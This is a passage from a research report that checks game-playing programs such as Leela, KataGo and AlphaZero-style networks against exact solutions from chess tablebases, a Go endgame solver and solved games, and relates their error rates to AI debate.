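| Queen against nothing | 20,743 | 109 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rook against nothing | 24,692 | 69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 175,623 | 4,429 | 3,075 | 36 | 6 |
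| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 141,104 | 1,547 | 4,011 | 46 | 1 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 177,263 | 644 | 252 | 0 | 0 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 474,896 | 19,066 | 20,884 | 423 | 52 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 449,807 | 18,756 | 6,132 | 13 | 4 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 643,187 | 35,549 | 13,227 | 196 | 26 |

Across all four-piece positions, the weak network without search erred once in 10, and the strong network without search erred once in about 430. With search, the strong network erred once in 29,000 at 400 simulations and once in 230,000 at 1,600. Training helped more than search overall, since the strong network without search made fewer errors than the weak network with 1,600 simulations. In the queen-against-rook and pawn-against-pawn endgames, though, the weak network with search did better than the strong network without it.

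Haque and colleagues report an error rate of 0.4% with 400 simulations for won positions with pawn against rook, up from 0.2% without search, but the 0.4% must be a mistake. It would mean thousands of errors, and they count only 196 in the whole ending. The thesis repeats the percentage, but its error counts fall steadily from 13,227 to 196, 73 and 26 as the search grows.

Drawn positions were often easier than won ones. The main exception was queen against rook, where few positions are drawn. The strong network's policy erred in 2% of the drawn positions in that endgame, compared with 0.15% of the won ones.

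### Decision depth

Haque and colleagues define a position's decision depth to measure how far ahead a player must see to choose correctly. In a won position, it is the number of half-moves to checkmate when the winner mates as quickly as possible and the loser holds out as long as possible. In a drawn position, it is the largest number of half-moves to checkmate after any losing move, because a player may have to see that far to recognise the move as a mistake.

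Haque gives an example in which White's queen on a7 checks Black's king on a1, and Black also has a queen. Black has five legal moves. Moving the king to b1 or b2 draws. The other three moves block the check with the queen, which loses the queen and leads to checkmate in 15, 15 or 17 half-moves, depending on the square. The decision depth is therefore 17.

Decision depth alone does not predict the policy's errors well. Without search, the strong network made some errors even at low depths. Its error rate was highest at depths that few positions have, whether those depths were low or high. Self-play may have rarely produced such positions, giving the network little chance to learn them. Haque and colleagues left counting the training positions for later work, so this explanation remains unconfirmed.

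Decision depth matters more when the engine uses search. In a 2024 talk on these results, Haque and colleagues reported that even a small search removed all errors at decision depths below 35. However, the thesis records a few errors at low depths with queen against queen and pawn against queen. Some errors remained at greater depths, but the error rate did not rise steadily with depth.

### How search can keep choosing the wrong move

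Leela starts each simulation with the move that has the highest total Q + U. Q is the average value of the positions it has examined after that move. U is a bonus that encourages it to explore. In the version of the formula that Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021) give in *Chess AI*,

U = C × P × √N / (1 + n),

where P is the policy's probability for the move, n is how often the search has tried the move, N is the total for all moves, and C grows slowly during the search. The bonus for a move shrinks as the search returns to it. At the end, Leela plays the move that it has tried most often.

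Search usually corrects a bad policy quickly. In one position with queen against queen, the policy gave a drawing move a slightly higher probability (0.107) than the winning move (0.097). But the network valued the position after the winning move at 0.35 and the position after the drawing move at 0.01, on a scale where 1 is a certain win. The search switched to the winning move after a few simulations.

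Search takes much longer when the values are also wrong. In one pawn-against-rook position, where White's pawn is one step from promotion and White has to move the king out of check, the decision depth is 59.

| King move | Result with best play | Policy's probability | Network's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| c3 | draw | 0.32 | 0.91 |
| d3 | win | 0.28 | 0.85 |
| d5 | win | 0.28 | 0.39 |

The drawing move starts with the highest value and the largest bonus, so the search tries it most often. It keeps the highest average for about 6,000 simulations, while the average for d3 slowly catches up. Leela does not switch immediately after that, because d3 still has fewer visits. Leela chooses d3 after about 12,000 simulations, far more than the 1,600 in the main test.

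In other positions, search replaces a correct move with a wrong one. With a white pawn on d2 and a black pawn on g7, White wins by pushing the pawn two squares, and the policy ranks that move first. But the network gives a slightly higher value to a king move that only draws, and with up to 1,600 simulations Leela plays the king move. In the winning line, both pawns become queens after several moves. White then checks the black king along the bottom row and captures the queen behind it when the king moves aside. The network evaluates the position as winning only near the end of this line. After about 2,200 simulations, the search has reached enough of those late positions to raise the pawn move's average value sharply, and from 2,700 on Leela plays the winning move.

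### Adding a fifth piece

For the thesis, Haque also tested a harder ending, queen and rook against queen, on a random 1% of its positions. This gave 830,716 positions where an error was possible.

| Simulations | Error rate, won positions | Error rate, drawn positions | Error rate, all positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.14% | 5.19% | 1.86% |
| 400 | 0.040% | 0.297% | 0.086% |
| 800 | 0.025% | 0.17% | 0.052% |
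| 1,600 | 0.011% | 0.105% | 0.028% |

In the five-piece ending, the strong network's error rate without search was eight times its average for the four-piece endings. With 1,600 simulations, it was about 65 times the four-piece average, though still only one error in 3,600 positions. Haque chose this ending partly because it contains difficult positions, so a typical five-piece ending might show a smaller increase, and the trend may not extend to endings with more pieces.

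In one position with a decision depth of 43, Leela chose the winning move for the first 36 simulations, then switched to drawing moves and did not return to a winning one until it had run 80,187 simulations. By contrast, in the position with the longest win in the ending, which takes 131 half-moves, the network picked a correct first move without any search.

### Stockfish and Leela compared

Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, looks at far more positions than Leela and spends much less computation on each. Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, compared Stockfish 15.1 with Leela 0.29, mostly without search, on 17 endings of up to five pieces, using a 1% sample for the five-piece endings. The paper calls Stockfish's choice without search a policy, though Stockfish's network scores positions and does not propose moves.

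Leela made mistakes in 1.32% of won positions and 1.07% of drawn ones, compared with 1.47% and 1.67% for Stockfish. These are averages, and the error rates differ widely between endings.

| Ending | Result with best play | Stockfish errors | Leela errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook against rook | win | 1.63% | 0.23% |
| Queen against rook | draw | 9.6% | 4.6% |
| Rook against pawn | draw | 4.12% | 3.14% |
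| Queen and rook against pawn | draw | 0.54% | 3.44% |
| Bishop and knight against pawn | win | 4.34% | 3.36% |
| Bishop and knight against pawn | draw | 7.5% | 3.55% |

Some of the errors were in positions that people would not find difficult. With queen and rook against pawn, 87% of Stockfish's errors in won positions came when White was attacking Black's last pawn. Sadmine and colleagues point out that human players usually don't miss the chance to capture it.

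These rates are weak evidence of how Stockfish plays at full strength. Sadmine and colleagues set both engines to a rating of 2850, the highest that Stockfish's strength setting then offered. Haque notes that Stockfish's lower skill levels work by sometimes choosing weaker moves. If the rating limit worked the same way, it caused some of the errors. Leela was also weaker than in the earlier study by Haque and colleagues. With queen against queen, it erred in about 0.96% of positions, compared with 0.15% for the strong network in that study. Sadmine and colleagues also added a search of up to 400 nodes on four sets of positions where the engines differed most. Both engines then made far fewer errors, and the gap between them narrowed, though Leela stayed ahead.

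### Plaskett's puzzle

Some positions with too many pieces for a tablebase still have a known answer, because somebody has found a forced win. The Dutch composer Gijs van Breukelen created a famous such position in 1970. When the grandmaster James Plaskett showed it to players at a tournament in Brussels in 1987, only Mikhail Tal solved it. Maharaj and colleagues gave a corrected version, with a forced checkmate in 15 moves, to Stockfish 14 and Leela.

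Stockfish found the checkmate after examining about 1.9 billion positions, which took 24 minutes on an ordinary processor. Leela had not found it after 60 million. Its policy gave the winning knight check a probability of 7.4% and a knight capture 15.8%, and it spent 92.5% of its search on positions after the capture. It estimated White's chance of winning after the knight check at 4.9%.

White is already behind in material and must also give up the knight on the third move. The benefit appears only at checkmate, so a search that concentrates on promising lines is unlikely to continue down this one. Stockfish also searched the line less deeply at first, but its much larger search eventually reached the end. When Maharaj and colleagues played the first move for Leela, it found the rest after searching 5.5 million positions, while Stockfish needed about 500 million from the same point.

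Leela searched 60 million positions and Stockfish searched 1.9 billion, but Leela does much more work on each position. In a computer chess final in March 2021, Stockfish examined about a thousand times as many positions per second as Leela. Using that ratio, Maharaj and colleagues estimate that Leela had 34 times as much computing power as Stockfish for the puzzle. The puzzle is a single position that its composer designed to mislead, so it doesn't provide an error rate. But it shows that a strong program can search for a long time and still miss a win because it searches the wrong moves.

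### Human errors: the position or the player

*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) uses tablebases of up to six pieces to study what predicts human mistakes. The data are 24.6 million moves from amateur games on an internet server and 880,000 from tournament games between top players, excluding lost positions.

Their main measure of difficulty is a position's blunder potential, written β. It is the share of legal moves that change the value for the worse, and so also the chance that a player moving at random would err. If 18 of 20 legal moves throw away a win, β is 0.9. A simple model fits the data well. It assumes that players are c times as likely to choose any given correct move as any given wrong one, which gives

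error rate = β / (c − (c − 1)β).

The best fit for c was about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the top players. At a blunder potential of 0.9, the model gives error rates of 38% for the amateurs and 8% for the top players. At 0.3, the amateurs' rate is only 3%, so the model predicts that top players err more often in dangerous positions than amateurs do in fairly safe ones. In the recorded games, too, players rated 2700, among the best in the world, made errors more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3.

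Anderson and colleagues compared the predictors on a sample they built so that half of the amateur moves were errors, which means guessing would be right 50% of the time. Predictions of whether a move was an error were right 75% of the time when based on features of the position, 55% when based on the two players' ratings, and 53% when based on the time left on the clock. Adding ratings and time to the position features did not improve the predictions.

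Skill still matters. When Anderson and colleagues compared many players in the same position, ratings alone predicted with 62% accuracy whether a player would err. Stronger players erred less in most positions, but in a few common ones they erred more often than weaker players. Anderson and colleagues could not explain these errors as deliberate gambles, because the player to move had a forced win and nothing to gain from giving it up.

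The Leela studies did not calculate blunder potential, so they don't show whether it also predicts engine errors. But engine errors do cluster in particular kinds of position, and for both humans and engines, an average error rate means little unless we know which positions it covers. A debater who rarely errs on ordinary questions could still err often on questions where most available arguments are wrong.

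### Longer searches and newer engines

One objection to the endgame studies is that tournament engines search much more than the engines tested. In the 2021 final, Leela examined about 140,000 positions per second. If each simulation examines one position, the largest search in the main test, 1,600 simulations, would take about a hundredth of a second. The position that needed 12,000 simulations would take less than a tenth of a second, and the one that needed 80,187 would take about 0.6 seconds. In a serious game, Leela would therefore avoid most of the errors that Haque and colleagues found. But Plaskett's puzzle required 60 million positions, which would take Leela about seven minutes at that speed, a long time to spend on one move.

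Engines can also consult the tablebases. According to *Syzygy tablebases*, a page of the Stockfish documentation, an engine that starts from a position in the tables searches only the moves that keep the win or draw. From a position with more pieces, it can look up the result whenever its search reaches a position in the tables.

Newer versions of Stockfish seem to gain less from endgame tablebases. *Stockfish github has nice syzygy test* (Jouni, 2020) reports that a development version of Stockfish 10 gained 10.55 ± 2.25 rating points from six-piece tables in slower test games. For Stockfish 15, the Chessprogramming wiki gives a gain of 2.7 points. *Brand-new Stockfish tablebase test* (Uski, 2025) quotes a test of Stockfish 17.1 over 50,000 fast games, in which the version without tables was weaker by 1.26 ± 1.46 points, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

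Stockfish 17.1 thus loses few points in fast games when it plays without tablebases, but the score does not measure its error rate, because the test games began from openings that strongly favored one side and errors that the opponent failed to punish did not affect the result. A stronger engine may also be worse at some exact tasks. A comment quoted in the forum thread *Stockfish can now win KRK ending?* (2026) describes a test in which Reckless, a newer engine, seemed worse than Stockfish 15 at finding checkmates, even with much more time. This observation is informal, and no count like the one by Haque and colleagues seems to exist for the engines of 2025 and 2026. The figures from the earlier studies are best read as a record of what training and small searches had achieved by 2023.

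How much the objection matters for debate depends on what help debaters could have. They can spend more computation before they reply, so the improvement with longer search is relevant. But they would have no equivalent of a tablebase, so nobody could check whether they had searched long enough.

### Few pieces and full boards

In their 2024 talk, Haque and colleagues conclude that programs like AlphaZero are clearly not close to perfect play. That seems too harsh for four-piece chess endings, where a small search left only one error in 230,000 positions. They base their conclusion partly on KataGo, a strong Go program that still failed on many endgame problems after much longer searches.

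Nobody can yet measure where full chessboards fall between these cases. More pieces usually mean more legal moves and longer lines before the result becomes clear, so a search is less likely to reach a position whose value is obvious. In the forum thread on tablebases, for example, Ajedrecista gave Stockfish 18 a ten-piece bishop ending in which only one move appears to draw. The engine chose that move and evaluated the position as equal after half a minute. As it searched further, it began to rate the position as slightly worse for White, and it took more than six minutes to return to an equal score. It kept the same move throughout, but no tablebase covers the position, so the final score of zero is still an estimate.

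The tests also count every legal position once, however unlikely it is to arise. In the eight-piece tables, 1.3% of the legal positions account for about half of those in real games, so an average over all legal positions can be misleading. If a program has mostly trained on positions like those in real games, its error rate on them could be well below the tablebase average. It could also be higher, because many tablebase positions are trivial, such as those where a queen can be captured for free, and two strong players would avoid them.

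Each position also tests only one move, whereas winning an ending can take dozens. A program that erred independently on one move in a thousand would spoil about 5% of wins that need fifty correct moves. A program that never changed the game value could still fail to win by moving back and forth in a won position until the fifty-move rule made it a draw. Haque and colleagues list this as a question for later work. No one chose the test positions to exploit a particular program's weaknesses, as an opponent who knew them might.

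## A Go program checked against an exact endgame solver

Every capture in chess leaves fewer pieces on the board, so tablebases can start from the smallest endings and work up. Go has no equivalent, because players fill the board with stones as the game goes on. In their talk, Haque and colleagues call chess a converging game and Go a diverging one. Near the end of a Go game, there are far too many possible positions to list in a table.

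Exact answers in Go therefore come from special cases, such as small boards. The largest boards that Kharma and Schintke solved have 30 points. The effort grows about tenfold for every two or three points added, and they estimate that a 6 by 6 board would take their 192-thread machine about 50 days or more. Programs can also solve some life-and-death problems, where the goal is to determine whether a group of stones can avoid capture. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analyses solvers that settled 83 of 106 such problems from a well-known book. In one problem, the solvers found a second winning move where the book gives only one, so published solutions are not always a safe substitute for exact ones.

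The closest match to the chess tests uses endgames that split into independent regions.

### Solving an endgame one region at a time

Decomposition search, a method that the computer scientist Martin Müller developed in the 1990s, analyses each region separately and then combines the results. Müller and Gasser (1996), in *Experiments in Computer Go Endgames*, describe the steps:

1. Find the stones that the opponent can never capture and the territory they surround. This part of the score is settled.
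2. Divide the remaining points into connected regions. Safe stones separate the regions, so a move in one cannot affect the score in another.
3. List the possible lines of play in each region. These must include lines in which one player moves twice in a row, because the opponent may have played elsewhere in between.
4. Score the finished positions in each region and work backwards to a value for the whole region.
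5. Combine the values and choose a move.

The simplest kind of region is a corridor, a dead-end strip of empty points with safe black stones along its sides and White at the open end. Suppose it is three points long. If Black plays at the entrance, two points of black territory remain. If White plays there, a corridor of length two remains. Black can close that one to keep one point, or White can enter it and leave nothing. Combinatorial game theory, the mathematics of games that split into parts, writes the value of the longer corridor as

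{2 | {1 | 0}},

with the result of Black's move to the left of each bar and the result of White's move to the right. Averaging the two sides gives a rough price. A corridor of length two is worth ½ to Black, halfway between 1 and 0. A corridor of length three is worth 1¼, halfway between 2 and ½. *Like Cheating on an Exam*, a post on a Go forum, gives these averages and the one for length four, and the same calculation extends to longer corridors.

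| Length | Worth after Black closes it | Worth after White enters it | Average worth now | Gain from moving first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 1/4 | 2 1/8 | 7/8 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 1/8 | 3 1/16 | 15/16 |
| 6 | 5 | 3 1/16 | 4 1/32 | 31/32 |

The last column is a simplified version of a move's incentive, which measures how much the move improves the position for the player who makes it. Formally, the incentive is the difference between a region's value before and after the move. *The Economist's View of Combinatorial Games* (Berlekamp, 1996) explains that a position's value shows who is ahead and the incentive shows how big the next move is.

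A small difference in incentive can change the score by a whole point. Suppose only two corridors are left, of lengths two and three, and it is White's turn. If White enters the longer one, two corridors of length two remain. Black closes one, White enters the other, and Black gets one point. If White enters the shorter one, Black closes the longer one and gets two points. White's two options differ by only a quarter of a point in average gain, but if White needed to hold Black to one point, entering the shorter corridor would be a value-changing error.

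Exact incentives are themselves games, so two of them cannot always be ranked. One move may gain more immediately while another threatens a larger gain later, and which is better can depend on the rest of the board. When one move's incentive is at least as good as all the others, the solver plays that move without searching further. Otherwise, it searches only the moves that no other move beats. Combining regions is still PSPACE-hard in the worst case, as Wolfe proved.

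In *Decomposition Search*, Müller (2000) compared the method with alpha-beta search, a standard exact algorithm that treats the board as a whole and skips lines that cannot affect the result. He started with one unsettled region and added the others one by one.

| Unsettled regions | Points in them | Nodes, decomposition search | Nodes, alpha-beta search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 21 | 39 |
| 3 | 10 | 31 | 5,905 |
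| 4 | 16 | 42 | 1,097,589 |
| 5 | 18 | 45 | 10,243,613 |
| 6 | 20 | 48 | 463,941,123 |

The computation needed for whole-board search grows exponentially with the size of the whole problem, because players can switch between regions in many different orders. With decomposition search, it grows exponentially only with the size of the separate regions. Decomposition search solved a 19 by 19 problem with 29 regions and 89 unsettled points in 1.1 seconds, finding an optimal line of 62 moves.

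Müller notes that his test problems have fully independent regions, completely safe territory and almost no kos, while real games usually mix endgame calculation with unfinished fights. He argues that the local positions and their values are still realistic.

### Testing KataGo

The 19 by 19 problem is number C.11 in a set of 22 from *Mathematical Go*, a 1994 book by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. White moves first in every problem and wins by half a point if both sides play perfectly, so White loses the game by giving up even one point. According to *Analyzing KataGo* (Husna, 2024), Berlekamp used an endgame of this kind to beat a Japanese champion, then swapped sides and won again. In Husna's tests, the solver likewise beat KataGo by half a point from both sides of one position. KataGo, which builds on AlphaZero's methods, was the strongest open-source Go program at the time.

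Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, tested the program more widely, on the 22 original problems and 22 modified versions. The modified versions keep the same local values but have clearer borders between regions so that the solver can analyse them. They also had the solver play perfect games against itself from nine of the modified problems, which gave 126 more positions. The last 371 positions came from simplified versions of C.11, in which settled territory replaces some of the regions.

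The study compared two networks. The strong one was among the best available in October 2022, with a self-play rating of about 13,490. The weak one was much smaller and was rated about 7,100. Each network chose moves first from its policy alone and then with a search of up to 100 visits. The table shows how often the chosen move was one of the solver's optimal moves, averaged over five runs.

| Test set | Positions | Weak, no search | Weak, 100 visits | Strong, no search | Strong, 100 visits |
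|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 40.0% | 43.6% | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Modified problems | 22 | 35.5% | 40.9% | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Perfect games | 126 | 78.4% | 84.0% | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Subsets of C.11 | 371 | 95.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

Most of the original and modified problems have only one or two winning moves, while positions in the two larger sets often have four to ten. Positions in the larger sets also get easier as each game goes on and fewer points remain unsettled. With 100 visits, the strong network made no mistakes in small endgames and only a few in large ones.

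The scores for the larger sets also count errors that do not change the winner. Black has already lost these games under perfect play, so a bad move by Black only loses points. One position from the C.11 subsets, which neither network solved with any amount of search, was already lost for Black.

A stricter test is whether the network chooses a move with the best incentive, as computed by the solver. In positions from the C.11 subsets where one incentive beat all the others, the strong network with 100 visits always chose a move that kept the best possible score, but it chose a move with the best incentive only 73.8% of the time. In the perfect-game positions, it kept the best score 97.6% of the time and chose the best incentive 85.0% of the time. Husna and Müller suggest that KataGo finds any winning move more readily than it detects small differences in strength between moves. Finding any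 winning move is enough when several moves win, but not when only the best one does.

### Searching a thousand times longer

Husna and Müller then doubled the search limit ten times, from 100 visits to 102,400. The weak network's success rate improved steadily but reached only about 60% on the original and modified problems. The strong network's rose at first and then fell. They take this to mean that even with this much search, choosing a correct move in several of the endgames depended partly on chance.

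The fall is weak evidence, because one problem in a set of 22 counts for 4.5 percentage points and Husna reports that success rates varied by 20% to 30% between runs. The more reliable finding is that, after the early gains, much larger searches did not consistently help. The largest search took nearly five hours for the 126 perfect-game positions, or more than two minutes per move, so search times of a fraction of a second do not explain KataGo's failures.

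In original problem C.3, White wins only by playing K1. The strong network's policy gives K1 a probability of 10% and gives three losing moves 35%, 17% and 11%. Husna and Müller extended the search beyond 200,000 visits, and KataGo switched between the three losing moves, J13, E5 and F11, without ever choosing K1. It gradually came to prefer F11, which began with a low probability, over J13, which began with a high one. K1's estimated value rose for a while and then fell. After 25,600 visits, nearly all further visits went to F11.

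Throughout the search, KataGo estimated White's chance of winning at 30% to 34%, whichever move White chose. The true figure is 100% after K1 and zero after the other three moves. In the chess example with two queens, search quickly corrected the policy because the value estimate rose sharply after the winning move. In C.3, the estimates after winning and losing moves are almost the same, so additional visits do little to steer the search back to K1.

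KataGo made the opposite misjudgement in the modified version of C.11. White has four winning moves, and KataGo began to choose one of them, P9, after about 1,600 visits. With more search, P9's estimated value fell and KataGo switched to C5, which loses. KataGo's estimated chances of winning stayed high after both the winning and the losing moves. Müller's solver had worked out the same problem in about a second more than 20 years earlier.

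### Corridors and captures

Husna and Müller had KataGo, using the strong network, play White against the solver to test whether it could keep a win until the end of the game. The games started from positions with at least five unsettled points. KataGo won 109 of the 120 games (90.8%) that began from perfect-game positions and all 333 games from the C.11 subsets. The solver won every game when it played White. KataGo's search limit was 100 visits according to Husna's thesis and the talk by Haque and colleagues, but 500 according to the later paper.

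KataGo's 90.8% win rate is lower than its 98.3% accuracy on single moves in nearly the same positions, as expected, because a win depends on a series of correct moves. The 11 losses are not independent, since the starting positions come from only nine perfect games, and KataGo may have lost several times by mishandling the same region.

One loss came from a simple 9 by 9 position in which KataGo and the solver played in completely different orders. Husna suggests that long corridors might have confused KataGo. This is plausible because moving first gains 15/16 of a point in a corridor of length five and 31/32 in one of length six, a difference of only 1/32. Choosing the wrong corridor can still lose a full point if it changes who gets the last valuable move.

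Husna and Müller also find that the network has not learned the correct relative values of these moves and often favors a simple capture worth slightly less. In the modified version of C.4, for example, only G1 wins, but the strong network's policy gave E3 a probability 34 percentage points higher than G1. Haque and colleagues call this position fairly simple and say that KataGo favors capturing moves too much.

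Human players also have trouble with such positions. *Like Cheating on an Exam* describes its author's surprise that a Go problem site rated one of the author's own endgame problems at 8 dan, a very high level. It argues that a much weaker player who had studied the theory should see the first few moves almost at once. These endgames may be hard mainly for players who do not know how to value the regions, however far ahead they can look.

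### Why search helped more in chess

In the chess endings, a search of 400 simulations cut the strong Leela network's error rate by a factor of about 67 with four pieces and about 22 with five. In Go, a search of 100 visits cut KataGo's error rate by a factor of about three in the perfect-game positions and by only about a third in the original problems. Using 400 visits in Go might have narrowed the gap with chess, but the scaling test gives little reason to expect it to close.

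Part of the difference is probably that search can detect mistakes more easily in chess. In a chess ending with few pieces, a search often reaches a position where a player has lost a queen or cannot avoid checkmate, and the value estimate changes sharply. In these Go endgames, a mistake may lose one point, which becomes visible only after dozens of moves across several regions. KataGo also searches the whole board, so it has to consider many orders of the same local moves. In Müller's comparison, exact whole-board search examined about 464 million nodes for only 20 unsettled points. KataGo searches far more selectively, but this works only if its value estimates guide it to the right lines.

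The choice of positions also explains some of the difference. The chess tests included many easy positions, but Berlekamp and Wolfe composed their problems so that approximating the values would not be enough to solve them. Plaskett's puzzle, which Leela failed to solve, is a closer chess equivalent of C.3. So the difference does not prove that search is generally less useful in Go.

The Go results suggest that more computation may not correct a debater's mistakes. A debate over a research plan might involve many separate minor objections, with time to pursue only a few. If a debater cannot tell which objection matters most, considering more possible exchanges may not help. A method that breaks the question into parts and values each one correctly might help much more, but few real questions divide as cleanly as these endgames.

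### Newer networks and wider tests

Husna and Müller tested one version of KataGo and took their hardest positions from a single set of 22 problems. The modified problems have the same local values as the originals, so they add little independent evidence. Husna and Müller acknowledge that the perfect-game positions and the C.11 subsets are much easier. To create harder 19 by 19 positions, they propose following a narrow winning line from the full C.11 problem instead of removing regions from it.

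KataGo has improved since then. In April 2026, its training site announced a new, very strong network whose name indicates 40 blocks (a measure of depth) and 768 channels (a measure of width). The strong network in the study had 18 blocks and 384 channels. The project has also released a network specially trained for 9 by 9 boards, the size of some of the test positions. KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* describes it as much stronger on that board than the main networks. That network might avoid some of the errors in the smaller endgames, but nobody seems to have published a test of either network against the solver.

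Other recent evidence compares KataGo only with itself. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that most opening lines KataGo had rated as draws are still rated as draws in the new edition of its opening books, but its evaluations of some other variations changed considerably. The changes show that some of the earlier evaluations were unreliable, but the unchanged ones could also be wrong, because there are no exact values to check them against.

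## Self-play programs checked against fully solved games

The exact tests of chess and Go programs cover only the last part of a game. In a fully solved game, researchers know the value of every position, so they can check each move throughout the game. They can see how a program plays when the consequences of a mistake are still many moves away, and whether it can keep a winning position to the end.

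Solved games also let researchers test two standards of play. *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) calls a player a champion if it gets the best possible result from the normal starting position against any opponent, and an expert if it plays optimally in every legal position. A champion can steer the game away from positions it does not understand. Theorem 1 requires the honest debater only to be a champion, since a winning strategy has to cover only the positions that can arise while the debater follows it. But the dishonest debater makes half the choices, so there may still be a vast number of positions to cover.

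### Two awari programs

Awari is a traditional African game with twelve pits and 48 stones. A player takes all the stones from one of their own six pits and drops them one by one into the pits that follow. If the last stone brings an opponent's pit to two or three stones, the player captures them, and whoever captures more than 24 wins. Romein and Bal (2002), in *Awari Is Solved*, worked backwards from the end of the game through all 889 billion positions, which took 144 processors 51 hours. They found that perfect play leads to a draw.

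They then checked eight games that two leading programs, Marvin and Softwari, had played against each other at the 2000 Computer Olympiad. Marvin chose a correct move 82% of the time and Softwari 87%, although people had assumed that both programs were almost perfect, according to Husna and Müller. Both programs had exact databases for positions with up to 34 stones, and each game stopped when it reached such a position, so all the errors came from earlier play. Some came as early as the third move, while the programs were still following their prepared openings.

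Romein and Bal count a move as wrong if it leads to fewer captures than possible, even if it doesn't change who wins. About half of the roughly 60 wrong moves in their annotated games changed the game value. These were about one in every 13 moves played. In the last game, Marvin made 13 wrong moves and still won. Ten of them only lost stones. The other three turned a won position into a drawn one, but each time Softwari soon made a mistake that returned Marvin to a won position.

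The errors of Marvin and Softwari show that experts can badly overestimate how close a program is to perfect play when they have no exact answers to compare it with. Both programs are much older than AlphaZero, so their errors are not evidence about self-play training. Romein's *Awari game score database* (2024) makes the full solution openly available, so researchers could run the same check on newer programs.

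### Small boards that self-play masters

The best evidence that self-play can reach optimal play comes from Hex. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, the largest size on which a program called MoHex can play perfectly. With a search of only 64 nodes per move, the best networks won as many games as MoHex over 128 games, with the two sides taking turns going first. Since the first player always wins Hex under perfect play, the networks must have won almost every game in which they moved first.

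The training computation needed for perfect play rose about sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and one column. On the 9 by 9 board, the fastest network took about three hours on one graphics card to come within 50 rating points of perfect play. At that level, it would score about 43% against a perfect opponent. If the trend continued, a 13 by 13 board would need about 2,400 times as much computation as a 9 by 9 board. We would expect such rapid growth from the hardness proofs, although Jones measured only seven board sizes.

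Jones also found that training and search can partly replace each other. With ten times as much training, a program could play equally well with about one fifteenth of the search. On a board of fixed size, a program with twice as much training computation as its opponent won about two thirds of their games.

In Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns and try to line up four of their own. The first player can force a win by starting in the middle column. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained AlphaZero-style networks of many sizes on this game. Playing strength rose steadily with size, and a network would score about 65% against one with half as many parameters. The trend stopped only when the largest networks came within 10 rating points of a perfect solver, a gap at which they would score about 49% against it. Results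 were similar in Pentago, where players try to line up five pieces and rotate a quarter of the board after each placement. The Pentago benchmark was not quite perfect, because it used exact answers for the opening and a trained program for the rest.

Both studies measured match results, so they show something close to champion play but give little evidence about expert play. A perfect opponent is also a fairly easy test, because in a lost position a solver may rate all its moves as equally good and not favor the one that would confuse this particular program. Neumann and Gros found that a network's errors on positions labelled by a solver predicted its playing strength poorly.

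### Connect Four and Chomp, move by move

Kong, Ram and Yu checked individual moves in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (July 2026). They trained AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and Chomp, repeated each training run with three random seeds, and had the trained programs play 60 games against themselves in each setting.

Chomp starts with a rectangle of squares. Players take turns picking a square and removing it along with everything below it and to its right. The top left square is poisoned, and whoever takes it loses. The first player can force a win on any board larger than one square, but the proof does not include a winning strategy. Kong, Ram and Yu therefore used a solver to find the winning moves.

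| Game | Games without an error | Moves that matched the solver |
|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 0 of 60 | 78.5% |
| Chomp, 9 by 10 | 0 of 60 | 60.9% |
| Chomp, 10 by 11 | 0 of 60 | 47.4% |

The Chomp percentages count only positions that the player to move could win, so every mismatch is an error that turns a win into a loss. On both rectangular boards, the program's first move was wrong in every game. In the 10 by 11 game that the paper prints in full, the first three moves were all errors, but every later move from a winning position was correct. By then much of the board was gone, so there was less to calculate.

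The program did much better on square boards. In the one game printed for each of the 9 by 9 and 10 by 10 boards, it found every winning move. It first took the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves a single row and a single column of equal length. It then copied its opponent, shortening the row whenever the opponent shortened the column, and vice versa. This strategy works on every square board. On non-square boards, the same first move leaves a row and column of unequal length, and the opponent can win by making them equal.

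The Connect Four figure is harder to interpret because the solver's score also rewards winning quickly and losing slowly, so a move can differ from the solver's choice without changing the game value. The paper includes one game of 39 moves, eight of which did not match the solver's choice. Three only sped up a loss or delayed a win. The other five changed the game value, including the opening move, which was in the wrong column and turned a won game into a lost one. If that game is typical, the mismatch rate overstates the number of value-changing errors, but there were still several per game.

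Kong, Ram and Yu also trained each Chomp program on only 7,000 self-play games and each Connect Four program on only 14,000. They did not test whether more training would remove the errors. Neumann and Gros's larger networks nearly matched a perfect solver at Connect Four, so some of these errors probably come from too little training or poorly chosen settings rather than from a limit of self-play itself.

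### Adding the solver's answers to training

The same study tested whether better feedback would help. Besides the usual terms for imitating the search and predicting the winner, Kong, Ram and Yu added a third term to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = policy loss + value loss + λ × label loss.

The label loss is small when the network gives high probability to moves that the solver marks as optimal, and λ sets the weight of this loss. The network's design, the search and the self-play stayed the same.

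| Game | Games without an error | Matching moves in those games | Matching moves in random positions, before labels | Matching moves in random positions, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 0 of 60 | 84.9% | 59% | 77% |
| Chomp, 9 by 10 | 34 of 60 | 94.8% | 50% | 100% |
| Chomp, 10 by 11 | 60 of 60 | 100% | 40% | 83% |

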